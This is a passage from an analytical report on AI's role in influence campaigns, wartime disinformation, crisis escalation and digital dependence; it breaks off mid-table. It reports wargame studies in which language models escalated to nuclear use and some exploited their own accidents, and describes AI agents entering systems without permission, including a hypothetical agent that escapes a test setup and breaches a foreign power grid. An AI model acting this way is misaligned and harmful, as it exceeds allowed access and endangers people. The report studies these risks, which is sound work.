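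That effect depends heavily on the rule the researchers choose beforehand. If they make the simulated users gullible, the campaign will do well. Olejnik and colleagues acknowledge that their measure "does not estimate real-world persuasion". The simulation could still be useful for comparing, for example, two ways of ordering a news feed while everything else stays the same. It would be evidence about public opinion only if it correctly predicted how a real campaign spread and how real people responded.

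### AI swarms and the sceptics

Three of the people behind IO Factory also co-wrote Schroeder and colleagues' warning about malicious AI swarms. They define a swarm as a group of AI agents that keep their identities and memories over time, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, and adapt to how people react. A swarm needs little human supervision and can work across platforms.

Schroeder and colleagues worry mainly about false consensus. People judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it. If thirty members of a local forum gradually come to oppose a military base, a reader may count thirty independent judgements, even if all thirty are accounts in a swarm controlled by one operator. The accounts don't need good arguments to have this effect. The swarm could also test many versions of a message and keep the ones that work. Schroeder and colleagues present these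 harms as conditional, and they accept that some people may respond by moving to smaller communities or relying more on trusted news outlets.

Simon, Altay and Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. According to a summary in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fears about the impact of generative AI on misinformation are overblown*, they doubted that better content or personal targeting would make much difference, since most people pay no attention to the messages. After the 2024 elections, Simon and Altay concluded in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025) that the large effects people had predicted did not happen and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. Another of their articles, *Generative AI and elections*, tells readers to worry more about humans than about AI systems. Schroeder and colleagues partly agree,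 since they regard domestic politicians as a major source of disinformation.

Schroeder and colleagues attribute the lack of a detectable effect from the Internet Research Agency's 2016 campaign partly to the limits of human labour. The agency had to pay people, who worked slowly and could test only so many ideas. On this view, the failures of older campaigns are a poor guide to what AI swarms will do.

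The evidence since 2023 supports each side on different points. The sceptics were right about personalisation, which added very little in the experiments of 2025. They were too doubtful about persuasiveness. The Oxford summary described the claim that AI would produce more persuasive content as unproven, but AI has since beaten champion debaters. The sceptics' point about attention still holds, and it is the most important one. A swarm would also need many accounts that platforms do not remove, which GoLaxy struggled to create.

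The documented campaign most like a swarm was run by a business that used Claude to operate its fake personas. None of their posts went viral, which is mildly reassuring, but a swarm would not rely on viral posts to create a false consensus. The experiments did not test whether swarms can create one either, because they used one-to-one conversations, and the 2024 elections took place before AI agents could run a campaign for months on their own. Swarms are a plausible danger, but there is still very little direct evidence of it.

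### Provoking a government without persuading its voters

Governments treat influence campaigns as hostile without waiting for proof that they persuade people. The European Union has called foreign information manipulation "one of the defining security and foreign policy challenges of the 2020s" (quoted in Ben-Am and Michlin-Shapir, *The Influence-Cybercrime Nexus*, 2026). The American National Security Strategy of November 2025 also names influence operations as something the country needs protection from, as Josh Goldstein points out in Georgetown McCourt School's *Full Spectrum Propaganda Explained*.

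An influence campaign reveals something about the intentions of whoever ordered it, so a government can reasonably object even to one that had little effect. When people linked to Chinese law enforcement plan to discredit a Japanese prime minister, the Japanese government has reason to be angry even if hardly anyone saw the memes. It also cannot know how many other campaigns it has missed.

The Internet Research Agency's tweets had no detectable effect on voters, but American prosecutors indicted the agency in February 2018, and its name became shorthand in Washington for Russian hostility. The theft of the Democrats' emails also caused some of the anger.

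Low Breakout ratings are therefore more reassuring about voters than about relations between states. A campaign that reaches no one can still cause a diplomatic dispute if the target government finds it and blames another state. AI makes campaigns cheaper, so governments have more of them to find. Schroeder and colleagues add that some operators may welcome exposure, because news of a hidden campaign can spread as much confusion and distrust as a successful campaign would.

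## How false content and misread incidents can worsen a crisis

In peacetime, an influence campaign that nobody reads can still anger the government it targets. False content can do more direct harm during a military crisis, when officials may have only hours to decide whether to strike and even a brief mistaken belief could affect their decision.

### Four routes from information to escalation

A government that wrongly believes its rival has bombed a port might retaliate. *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (2026), by BASIC, a British think tank that works on nuclear risks, describes governments that assume the other side always acts in bad faith. Such a government reads even unclear signals as hostile, so it may accept a fake that fits its suspicions.

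An angry public can make it politically harder for a leader to back down. Political scientists call the domestic political damage a leader suffers for retreating an audience cost. A fake video of a minister apologising to the enemy could increase that damage even if the whole cabinet knows the video is fake, so good intelligence gives little protection. But false content can also reduce the damage, because people who believe their side has just won a great victory may be happy to stop fighting.

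Time pressure makes both false content and misread incidents worse. Suppose experts need six hours to establish that a video is fake. A government that expects another missile within the hour cannot wait for them, though it could if it had a day to decide. AI adds to the pressure by increasing the number of videos the experts have to check.

A government may blame its rival for an accident or for something a third party did. This can be an honest mistake, since states sometimes use proxies to hide their role or pass off deliberate acts as accidents.

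### India and Pakistan, May 2025

The fighting between India and Pakistan began with a dispute over blame that had nothing to do with AI. On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, a tourist destination in Indian-administered Kashmir. India accused Pakistan of sponsoring the attack, and Pakistan denied it. According to the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), little public information tied Pakistan to the group responsible, but most outside governments accepted India's conclusion because of Pakistan's long record of supporting militants. India refused Pakistan's offer to take part in a joint investigation. Former Indian officials told BASIC that a bad experience after the 2008 Mumbai attack had made India sceptical of such offers.

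On 7 May India struck nine sites in Pakistan, and the two countries fought with missiles, drones and artillery until a ceasefire on 10 May. Fewer than 200 people seem to have died, but it was the most serious military crisis between the two nuclear powers in decades.

Khan, Raj and Khan (2025) collected 1,200 social media posts about the conflict for the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, a Washington think tank. The table lists some of the false claims they reported in *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War*.

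| False claim | Supposed evidence | Who spread it |
|---|---|---|
| The Indian navy had attacked Karachi | A picture of a naval drill in 2023 | Several Indian news outlets and a government minister, Kiren Rijiju |
| A coup had removed Pakistan's army chief, and India had seized Islamabad | Doctored news tickers and video clips | Indian news outlets, including Zee News |
| A Pakistani general had admitted losing two fighter jets | AI-generated video | An Indian journalist and the outlet Sudarshan News |
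| Indian strikes had ruined a stadium in Rawalpindi | AI-generated image | An X user whose post got 9.6 million views |
| Indian troops had raised a white flag | None | X accounts posting nearly the same message |
| Radiation was leaking in Pakistan | Hospital photographs from the Covid-19 pandemic and a forged government letter | Large Indian X accounts, all at around midnight |

*The Digital Frontier* (Sagar and Mahajan, 2025) describes a deepfake in which India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, seemed to apologise for the strikes. India's official fact-checkers quickly exposed it. Other deepfakes showed both prime ministers admitting defeat, according to the policy website South Asian Voices, while Pakistani state media claimed that Pakistan had destroyed an Indian S-400 air defence system. After the ceasefire, a doctored clip in which President Trump accused India of breaking it got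 more than 344,000 views on Facebook, according to Full Fact's *Video of Donald Trump talking about India and Pakistan is a deepfake* (2025).

The most common false content on both sides was old or unrelated footage, which means much of this would have happened without AI. The stadium picture had no Community Note, a correction that X's users write and rate. Khan and colleagues found that only 73 of 437 posts, about one in six, had one.

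Khan and colleagues conclude that the disinformation fed the escalation. But their evidence is about who saw and repeated the false claims, and nobody has publicly shown that either government ordered a strike because of one. This is not very surprising, because at least one government could easily check most of the claims. The Indian navy knew it had not attacked Karachi, and Pakistani officers could look at the port. The navy later said it had prepared a strike on the city but not carried it out, so the rumour was closer to the truth than most people spreading it could have known.

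False reports about something hidden inside a rival's territory, such as a radiation leak, are more dangerous because the other government cannot go and look. The radiation story spread on the night of 12 May, after the fighting had stopped. If it had spread three nights earlier, Indian or Pakistani officers might have had to consider whether someone had hit a nuclear site.

Misjudgement worsened the crisis mainly because the Indian and Pakistani governments interpreted real events differently. In BASIC's interviews, the Indian account began with the killings at Pahalgam and treated India's strikes of 7 May as limited retaliation. The Pakistani account began with those strikes and treated India as the aggressor. BASIC concludes that deliberate escalation mainly drove the crisis, although there were also risks of accidental and inadvertent escalation. The Stimson Center likewise finds that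 both governments tried to calibrate their actions, though each was sometimes surprised by the other's choices.

The effect on the public is harder to judge. Another analysis by BASIC found that the usual ways of controlling information broke down more than in past crises, which made four days of fighting feel disproportionately intense. Invented victories could have increased demands for more strikes, but they could also have made it easier to stop fighting. Both governments declared victory, and BASIC counts face-saving stories among the things that helped contain earlier crises between the two countries.

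### The Iran conflicts of 2025 and 2026

According to the European Digital Media Observatory, people posted so many real pictures in the first hours of the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025 that there was little need for recycled ones. Some users dismissed genuine photographs as fake, including one of a corpse in the rubble in Tehran. AI-generated scenes, such as one of Tel Aviv in ruins, appeared soon after Iran fired missiles back.

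Official sources on both sides then spread misleading material. The BBC's *Israel-Iran conflict unleashes wave of AI disinformation* reports that Iranian state media shared an AI-generated image of a downed F-35 fighter, and that the Israeli military posted old, unrelated footage of missile barrages. Several news organisations also mistakenly republished the PRISONBREAK network's fake video of the strike on Evin Prison.

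The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in 2026 brought far more synthetic content. Copeland, a journalist at BBC Verify, reported that false AI videos and satellite images had received hundreds of millions of views. Many came from online creators who made money from the traffic, so wartime fakes can spread widely without a government planning it. Tuquero (2026) found that Iran also released AI-generated imagery through state-affiliated channels and used fake accounts to spread favourable messages.

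Some of these fakes looked like the evidence analysts use. Tehran Times, a state-affiliated newspaper, published a satellite image that supposedly showed damage to an American radar facility in Qatar. According to TechBriefly (2026), which summarises BBC Verify's work, someone had made it with a Google AI product from a real picture of an American naval base in Bahrain. Older kinds of fakery also spread. Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, reposted a video game clip as real combat, then deleted it.

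Nobody has publicly tied a military decision in either war to one of these fakes. The American armed forces could check whether their own radar was working without relying on a newspaper. A fake satellite image would be more dangerous to a government that has no satellites of its own and must quickly decide, for example, whether to let a neighbour's aircraft use its bases.

Fake images of the Iran war may have helped discredit real evidence. Atkinson (2026), in *AI clips, old footage add to Iran war misinformation*, exposed a fake image of wrapped bodies after a strike on an Iranian school. A government accused of killing civilians can point to such an image to cast doubt on genuine ones.

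Leaders also used AI openly. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's official account posted a video in which he seemed to urge Iranians, in Farsi, to overthrow their government. Netanyahu does not speak Farsi, and the audio was AI-generated, according to Eurovision News Spotlight's *AI on the frontlines*. The Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes* describes Lego-style animations from Iran's side that nobody could mistake for news. Such animations are unlikely to start a war by mistake. A synthetic speech from a leader's real account is more worrying because, if people come to expect such speeches, an AI-generated voice will no longer be a sign that an announcement is false.

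### Japan, China and Takaichi's remarks on Taiwan

A covert campaign can also run alongside a diplomatic dispute without causing it. In October 2025, people linked to Chinese law enforcement were already planning to discredit Sanae Takaichi. On 7 November Takaichi, by then prime minister, told the Japanese parliament that a Chinese naval blockade of Taiwan could be a "survival-threatening situation" for Japan, in which its forces could fight to defend another country. *Few signs of thaw in Japan-China relations* (Johnson and Yoshida, 2026) reports that no sitting prime minister had previously described a specific case of such a situation.

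Beijing's open response was much more forceful than the covert campaign. Over the following year it reimposed a ban on Japanese seafood, warned tourists not to visit Japan and restricted rare-earth exports. Chinese exports to Japan of yttrium oxide, a rare-earth compound, fell from 887 tons in the first nine months of 2025 to 18 tons in the same months of 2026.

In October 2026, experts told CNA that China and Japan seemed to be testing whether they could repair relations, in *Decoding Japan PM Takaichi's 'important neighbour' message to China* (2026). In November a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson complained that the Japanese authorities had "not moved at all", according to Xinhua's *China says Japanese authorities fail to correct wrongdoings* (2026). Japan Today's *Takaichi leaves China without summit with Xi on APEC sidelines* reports that Prime Minister Takaichi attended a summit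 in Shenzhen later that month but left without formal talks with Xi Jinping.

Disinformation explains very little of the dispute over Taiwan. China objected to something Takaichi really said, and memes with a hundred views did not create the disagreement. It has more likely lasted because neither leader can easily back down. Beijing has publicly demanded a correction, so Takaichi would have to give way in front of Japanese voters, or Xi would have to drop the demand publicly. The covert campaign could still make a settlement harder, because Japanese officials who know about it have another reason to doubt Chinese assurances.

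### Simulated crises with language models

A government might also misjudge a crisis because of bad advice from an AI system. Armed forces are already trying out language models for planning and analysis, and researchers have tested how such models behave when they play the role of governments.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment of this kind. In each game, one model played all eight invented countries for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes. The researchers ran 150 games, ten for each of five models in each of three scenarios, and scored how escalatory the actions were.

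None of the models reduced tension significantly over time, and all tended to build up their armed forces. In the scenario with no initial conflict, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. Nuclear strikes made up about 0.2% of its actions there, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched any. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training chose nuclear strikes about 7% of the time, and once gave "We have it! Let's use it" as its reason.

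In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which are now very old models, in games where two players led rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced.

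At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games and threatened a strategic nuclear attack in 76%. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering.

Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 much more aggressive. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games but in every game with a fixed end. This only loosely supports the worry about rushed decisions, because the models were told they would lose if they were behind at the end, but had just as much time to think. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne could not fully isolate the effect of the deadlines.

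The game's rules reward escalation, which makes the nuclear results much less alarming. On each turn, territory shifts towards the side that took the more escalatory action, and a side that gains enough territory wins, so a model that makes concessions while its opponent escalates moves towards defeat. Real leaders may gain nothing from using a nuclear weapon and have a great deal to lose, including their lives. Payne also acknowledges that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in every finding.

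Studies with other designs have produced very different results. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put single multiple-choice questions to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In questions about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, but the models threatened to use them in 8% to 22% of their answers.

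Part of the gap between less than 2% and Payne's 95% arises because the first figure is a share of answers and the second is a share of whole games. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and either side could use nuclear weapons on any turn, which gives about 32 choices per game. If each choice carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, almost half of the games would include it. The game's rules and the momentum of a long crisis may account for much of the remaining gap.

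An AI adviser's answers are unstable, and an official who asked a question only once would not know this. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same question about escalation five times, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, a model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some answers and something milder in others.

The language in which a model analyses a crisis can affect its advice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models in a game where launching a nuclear weapon guaranteed victory and the opponent could not retaliate. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch 40% of the time in English and never in Japanese. Five other models recommended a launch in most cases, whatever the language.

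*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with human players in four crisis scenarios. The models made choices similar to people's in the first rounds but diverged later, and they mostly justified their choices by appealing to stability and cooperation. Together with Payne's results, this suggests that the design of a game strongly affects how warlike the models look. These games cannot show how likely a real war is, or what a president would do after reading a model's advice.

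### When an AI agent's accident looks like an attack

AI could also create an incident by itself. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task using tools, such as a web browser, without a person approving each step. In 2026 AI companies disclosed that their agents had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission.

Suppose an American company asks an agent to find weaknesses in a copy of a power company's network. Because of a mistake in the setup, the agent can reach the internet, where it finds a real power company in China running the same software. The agent guesses a password, copies some files and looks for a way into the control system. The Chinese engineers who discover the intrusion can trace the traffic to an American data centre. The techniques look professional and a foreign military might choose such a target, and the engineers have no way to tell that the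 intrusion was unintended.

During a crisis, officials are more likely to mistake an accident for an attack, even when the evidence is the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country normally suffers one accidental intrusion by an AI agent and one deliberate intrusion by its rival each month, and that the two look identical. Officials who always blame the rival will be right half the time. If the rival increases its intrusions to nine a month during a crisis, they will be right 90% of the time. Blaming the rival is then reasonable, but officials who do so will still treat the accident as an attack.

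Payne's simulation created a similar problem by sometimes replacing a model's chosen action with a more escalatory one, without telling the opponent that the change was accidental. At least one such accident occurred in 86% of the games. Some models tried to exploit their own accidents, reasoning that the opponent might now think them dangerously unpredictable. Accidents also turned two of GPT-5.2's choices, which were already extreme, into all-out nuclear war.

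A real government would have more ways to explain itself. An agent's developer usually has a record of the agent's instructions and actions, which is more than most victims of hacking see. But the company would have to notice the accident, tell its own government quickly and agree to show the record to a foreign rival, which might suspect a forgery. A denial alone would do little to convince the rival, because the United States would also deny a deliberate attack. If governments began to accept AI accidents as an excuse, states could use it to cover deliberate attacks.

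No government is known to have mistaken an AI accident for a state attack. States have usually answered cyber intrusions with accusations, sanctions or intrusions of their own rather than military force. The danger would be much greater if an AI agent got into a system connected with nuclear weapons, or if the countries involved were already close to fighting.

### What leaders know that the public does not

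The strongest reason to doubt that fakes will start wars is that leaders have other sources of information, including satellites, intercepted communications and reports from their own forces. They also know that social media is full of rumours, and they can talk to each other. India says it used a military hotline on 7 May 2025 to tell Pakistan that its strikes were limited, and the Stimson Center credits the United States with a major role in ending that crisis.

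This argument explains the record since 2025 fairly well, but it applies mainly to misjudgement by well-equipped governments. Secret intelligence does not calm an angry crowd. Leaders can use it to confirm that a building is still standing more easily than to learn why a rival moved its troops, and they can misread it when they already expect the worst. Officials who know the truth may also still repeat a useful falsehood.

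AI can also help detect false images. Google's SynthID tool identified the false image of the American radar site by detecting a watermark, a hidden signal that Google's products add to what they generate. A faker can avoid detection by this method by using a product that doesn't add the watermark. Chatbots are less dependable. During the 2025 war, X's chatbot Grok wrongly identified some AI-generated videos as real, and an analyst told PolitiFact that people should not rely on a chatbot's conclusions about war images.

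Governments can also limit rumours by publishing their own evidence early. According to the Reuters Institute's *Truth is the casualty*, Indian authorities held press conferences with images of the damage as soon as they had launched the strikes of May 2025. Jency Jacob, who edits the fact-checking website BOOM, thought this satisfied Indian audiences for a time, so they felt less need to invent pictures. The press conferences did not prevent a surge of misinformation on 7 May. Publishing early also works only when a government has something it wants to show, and India has been much less forthcoming about the aircraft it probably lost that day.

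## What digital colonialism means and how dependent countries are

Most countries use AI that depends on chips, data centres and models belonging to foreign companies, most of them American. Critics call this dependence digital colonialism, comparing it with the European empires. People can reasonably disagree about the comparison, but researchers can measure much of the dependence.

### What the theories take from colonial history

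Kwet's essay *Digital colonialism* defines the term as the use of digital technology to dominate another country or territory politically, economically and socially. In an earlier article, *Digital colonialism is threatening the Global South* (2019), Kwet warned that Silicon Valley companies were taking over the digital economies of poorer countries. In South Africa, for example, Google and Facebook dominated online advertising.

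Kwet uses colonial history to show why owning infrastructure matters. European powers built railways and ports, shipped raw materials home, and sold the colonies goods made from them. In the digital version, companies own the cables and data centres, data is the raw material, and AI services are the finished goods. Kwet also argues that intelligence agencies in rich countries work with their own technology companies to spy on people in poorer ones. Kwet's remedy is to put technology under people's direct control, so a national company that merely copied Google would solve only part of the problem.

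Couldry and Mejias (2019), in *Making data colonialism liveable*, focus more on people's lives than on nations. They argue that the methods of dispossession have changed since the age of empires, but the aim is still to acquire "territory" and resources from which capital can extract value. The territory is now everyday life, which phones and platforms turn into data. According to The Ideas Letter's *Digital Bandung*, two of their books compare online terms and conditions to the *Requerimiento*. Spanish conquerors read this document to indigenous Americans, who could not understand it but had to accept Spanish rule or face enslavement.

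In *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa*, Birhane (2020) argues that companies now play the role the colonial state once did, with the same confidence that they know what other people need. In 2016 Facebook announced that it was mapping the population of most of Africa from satellite images, and justified the project partly as humanitarian aid. Birhane objects that Facebook had given itself authority over what counted as knowledge about Africans.

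Imported technology can also be unsuited to local conditions. Mammogram screening is not effective at reducing breast cancer deaths in sub-Saharan Africa, where patients tend to be younger and treatment is scarce. Physical examination works better for them. Birhane expects similar mistakes from imported medical AI, but does not reject AI, or even Western AI. One of the paper's examples of beneficial AI is a model that a Kenyan researcher and her team built to detect disease in cassava plants.

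These theories imply different remedies. If a Kenyan company replaced Facebook and collected just as much data about Kenyans, the country would be less dependent on foreigners, which is Kwet's concern. But the company's data collection would still fit what Couldry and Mejias call data colonialism.

### Objections to the comparison

Colonial powers conquered territory and ruled it by force, and no technology company has done that. The Ideas Letter adds that people living under colonial rule could hardly miss it, whereas most people never notice companies collecting their data. Birhane, Couldry and Mejias accept that the methods differ but reply that the purpose is similar. This reply preserves the comparison but makes it less informative, because if colonialism requires neither conquest nor force, it is hard to say which unequal trading relationships would not count.

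Several scholars therefore want history to be used more carefully. *Decolonising “Data Colonialism”* criticises Couldry and Mejias for treating colonialism as if it had one fixed essence. Halpern accepts that colonial history still shapes data systems, but wants researchers to trace how particular colonies led to particular systems instead of drawing broad analogies. The commentary *Data colonialism* finds the concept useful but argues that it focuses too much on resource extraction and too little on European claims to objective knowledge, which Birhane's example of the population map does address.

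Another objection to the colonial comparison is that users benefit. People enjoy their phones, and an essay in The Ideas Letter argues that critics who dismiss this as a "myth of convenience" will struggle to explain why so few users want to be liberated. But colonial trade also brought goods that local people wanted, so benefits alone don't refute the comparison. Because of these benefits, though, a government could hurt its own citizens by cutting them off from foreign services. The same essay says that more than half of Americans own shares in technology companies, often through their pensions. Most Kenyans don't, which favours Kwet's focus on nations over a theory that treats all users alike.

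Governments also choose these services, and some refuse them. India forced Facebook to cancel Free Basics, which offered free access to a limited set of websites, and Brazil has used its courts against X. Theorists of digital colonialism can answer that empires usually ruled through local intermediaries, so signing a contract does not prove that a country was free to refuse it. That is true, but people in a colony could not vote out the government that signed. How much choice a country has depends on its size and on whether another supplier exists.

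The other supplier is often Chinese. Kwet replied, around 2021, that American companies were far more dominant, taking 76% of profits in software and IT services among the world's largest listed companies, compared with 10% for Chinese ones. He made exceptions for Huawei's 5G networks, Chinese surveillance cameras and TikTok. His reply is weaker now that Chinese open-weight models have become popular. Couldry and Mejias (2022) avoid the problem by including China, North America and Europe in the same history. Their theory accounts better for China as a supplier, but it is less useful for working out which governments could put pressure on which others.

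### Where AI compute is and who owns it

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, assess a country's control over computing power by asking how much AI compute is on its territory, which country the data centres' owners come from, and which country designed the chips. They examined nine cloud providers that together have about 70% of the global market. Three are American (Amazon, Google and Microsoft), three Chinese (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent) and three European (Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud).

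ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports a count of 225 cloud regions, which are clusters of large, connected data centres whose computing power customers can rent. Of these, 132 had AI chips, and they were in just 33 countries. The European Union had 27 of the 132, the United States 26 and China 22. Twenty-four of the 33 countries had chips suitable for training models, while the other nine had only chips suited to running them. Brazil was the only one of the 33 in South America, and South Africa was the only one in Africa.

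Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its location. According to Deloitte, the same research found that American and Chinese companies manage 90% of AI compute. Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, which charts the Oxford data, puts American chipmakers' share of AI chips above 95% and finds that only the United States and China have domestic suppliers. If a country counts as sovereign only when its own companies run data centres on its own soil, the United States, China and a handful of European countries qualify. Requiring domestic chips as well would leave only the United States and China, though factories in Taiwan make most of the American chips.

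A count of regions does not show how many chips each one holds. The United States has 20% of the regions with AI chips, but Epoch AI estimates from customs records that it has 72% of the world's AI compute. The census therefore makes computing power look more evenly spread than it is. But the census also leaves out small local providers and data centres that companies or governments keep for their own use, so a country with no region in the census may still have some AI chips.

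Change is also hard to measure from these counts. A 2023 pilot study described by the OECD found 187 regions, but it covered six providers instead of nine. Deloitte expects the share of AI compute managed by companies from outside the United States and China to double by 2030, which would still leave about 80% with companies from those two countries.

### South Africa and Kenya, layer by layer

South Africa has more AI infrastructure than any of its neighbours, but much of it depends on foreign companies.

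| Layer | South Africa's position | Who could restrict it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | No domestic supplier of AI chips | The United States and Taiwan |
| Data centres | AI cloud regions on its own soil | South Africa and the foreign owners |
| Cloud providers | None of the nine in the census is South African | The providers and their home governments |
| Models | Can rent foreign models or download open-weight ones | The developer, if the model is rented |
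| Undersea cables | Equiano and 2Africa, alongside other cables | The cables' owners, or anyone able to cut them |
| Everyday software | Microsoft had contracts with at least five of nine provincial education departments | Microsoft and its home government |

Hosting the data centres gives South Africa some power. Its officials can inspect the buildings, tax them and enforce local privacy law. They could also seize the buildings, but would then have to run the cloud without the owner's engineers or software updates. Hawkins and colleagues point out that attracting data centres makes supply more secure but also uses local land, water and energy.

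The undersea cables Equiano and 2Africa are a less serious weakness for Africa than their ownership suggests. Alphabet, Google's parent company, built Equiano, and Meta leads the group behind 2Africa. The Mozilla Foundation, promoting a paper that calls both projects digital colonialism, warns that they let Meta and Alphabet own infrastructure that carries up to 95% of Africa's internet traffic. That figure probably describes undersea cables in general, because others also serve Africa. A country with six cables is safer than a country with two, whoever owns the new ones, because traffic can usually take another route when one fails.

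Software in schools may be harder to replace. Kwet describes Microsoft training South African teachers to use its products and supplying Windows tablets to a university. Pupils who grow up with one company's software may prefer it as adults, when some of them will write software themselves. Microsoft also proposed that the education department collect data "for the lifecycle of the user", from school into working life for those who kept their accounts. These examples are about five years old, and the data collection was only a proposal, but they show how an institution can gradually come to depend on a supplier without anyone deciding that it should.

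None of the AI cloud regions in the census is in Kenya, so a Kenyan company that rents AI chips from one of the nine providers has to use a data centre abroad. The Kenyan government has focused much of its effort on training people in AI, cybersecurity and data science. The Oxford School of Global and Area Studies' *Rethinking Digital Sovereignty* argues that these programmes bring foreign technology firms into public institutions and prepare Kenyans for lower-value work, so they change the form of dependence without ending it. This seems too pessimistic about training. Renting servers does not give a government servers of its own, but an engineer who learns on Google's tools can later use other tools or start a company.

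### Data and the people who label it

Much of the data that leaves poorer countries is a by-product of ordinary services. Birhane describes African lenders that use a customer's location, browsing history and spending on phone credit to decide whether to make a loan. Countries can also bargain with data. Iceland offered OpenAI high-quality data in a partnership meant to preserve the Icelandic language. A country whose language has little text online may have more to offer than its size suggests, though it can't bargain with the same text again after handing it over.

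AI companies also need people to label data, for example by marking pedestrians in photographs so that a model can learn to recognise them. Kwet compares such workers in China and Africa to colonial labourers who produced raw materials. The essay's pay figures are for a related job, removing disturbing posts from social media. A moderator in India could earn as little as $3,500 a year, even after a rise from $1,400. Those figures are too old to show what labellers earn in 2026.

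Supplying cheap labour gives a government very little power over the companies that buy it. If Kenya demanded much higher wages for data labelling, an AI company could move the work to India or the Philippines. Minerals can give a government more power, because buyers can't move a mine and some supplies are concentrated in one country. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, for example, supplies more than 70% of the world's cobalt, which manufacturers use in batteries. Poorer countries contribute a good deal to AI, but often in ways that don't help them bargain over chips or models.

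### Buying sovereign AI from American companies

Governments have responded to their dependence by pursuing digital sovereignty, which is a state's ability to decide how the digital systems it relies on are run, and to keep them running. According to *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026), a 2010 Chinese government white paper introduced the related idea of internet sovereignty. Sovereign AI is AI capacity that a country claims to own or control. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, one of its keenest promoters, told an audience in Paris in 2023 that "every region and every country needs to build their sovereign AI".

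In the Stanford HAI study *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) examined what companies sell as AI sovereignty. They reviewed public announcements by Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and OpenAI up to June 2026, and counted only projects that met set criteria, such as Nvidia or its partners calling a site an "AI factory". They also looked at a selection of smaller companies around the world.

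An AI factory is a ready-made data centre for AI, with chips, networking and software that already work together. Meinhardt and colleagues found them in 25 countries, including Armenia, Ecuador and Vietnam. Nvidia's reported sales of sovereign AI come to about $30 billion, or 14% of its revenue. A national telecoms company often runs the data centre, so the data stays in the country. But software written for Nvidia's chips needs extensive rewriting before it will run on another company's, so each new program makes switching more expensive.

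The big cloud companies sell several degrees of separation from the United States.

| Type of cloud | Who runs it | What the customer gains | What dependence remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloud with added controls | The American company | Data stays in a chosen area, and the customer may hold the encryption keys | The company must still obey American law |
| Partner-run cloud | A local company using American technology | Some protection against American demands for data | Google's or Microsoft's technology |
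| Disconnected cloud | Local staff with security clearance | The system can keep working if outside connections fail | American technology, and doubts about how separate some systems are |

The French defence company Thales owns most of S3NS, a partner-run cloud in France that uses Google's technology. AWS has built a separate European cloud staffed by EU residents but still owns it, so Meinhardt and colleagues consider its legal protection narrower.

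OpenAI's programme for countries offers governments access to its AI but not ownership of it. Meinhardt and colleagues counted 18 partnerships, about half of them connected with OpenAI's Stargate data centres and six concerned only with education. Governments can adapt ChatGPT to local languages and needs, but they can't inspect or change the underlying model. OpenAI runs the programme in coordination with the US government and presents it as a democratic alternative to Chinese AI, although Stargate's first major partner abroad was the United Arab Emirates, which is not a democracy.

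Local companies are seldom independent either. Sovereign Australia AI plans to build a model for Australians, but it relies on Nvidia's chips. Meinhardt and colleagues found similar foreign dependencies throughout their sample. They conclude that sovereign AI products give countries real control over some things, especially where their data is and which law applies to it, but often deepen their reliance on American suppliers.

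The count of deals is solid, but it comes from announcements, and some of these projects may never open. OpenAI has already shelved its Stargate project in Britain. The researchers also didn't measure how dependent any country was before and after a purchase. They base their conclusion on the cost of switching suppliers, which is a good reason to expect dependence to grow. But a government that buys its first thousand AI chips may become both more dependent and better off, because it had no access to lose before. Stanford HAI has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and AWS, and one of the researchers is a consultant to Google. These ties make the criticism of those companies more credible, but they are also a reason to look harder at the advice that governments should accept some dependence on them.

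The Trump administration is promoting American exports as "sovereign AI". CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, finds this ironic because many countries developed the idea to rely less on the United States. The chip rule of November 2026 could add to that reliance. It requires a Brazilian cloud company to apply for American permission to buy advanced chips, while Amazon can bring the same chips into Brazil without permission.

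Brookings (2026) recommends "managed interdependence", in which governments work out where they depend on others at each layer, find more suppliers and adopt technical standards that make switching easier. This is more realistic than trying to make everything at home. But a country that spreads its data across Amazon, Google and Microsoft is protected only against trouble at one company, because an American law or order could apply to all three.

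### American clouds, Chinese equipment and downloaded models

Buying from China as well as the United States protects a country better against an American order, but the two often supply different things. The Oxford School of Global and Area Studies notes that Chinese firms often build Africa's digital infrastructure, while Birhane's examples of dominant platforms are all Western. A supplier's lasting power over a buyer depends partly on what the supplier has to do after the sale.

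| | American cloud | Chinese-built network | Downloaded open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
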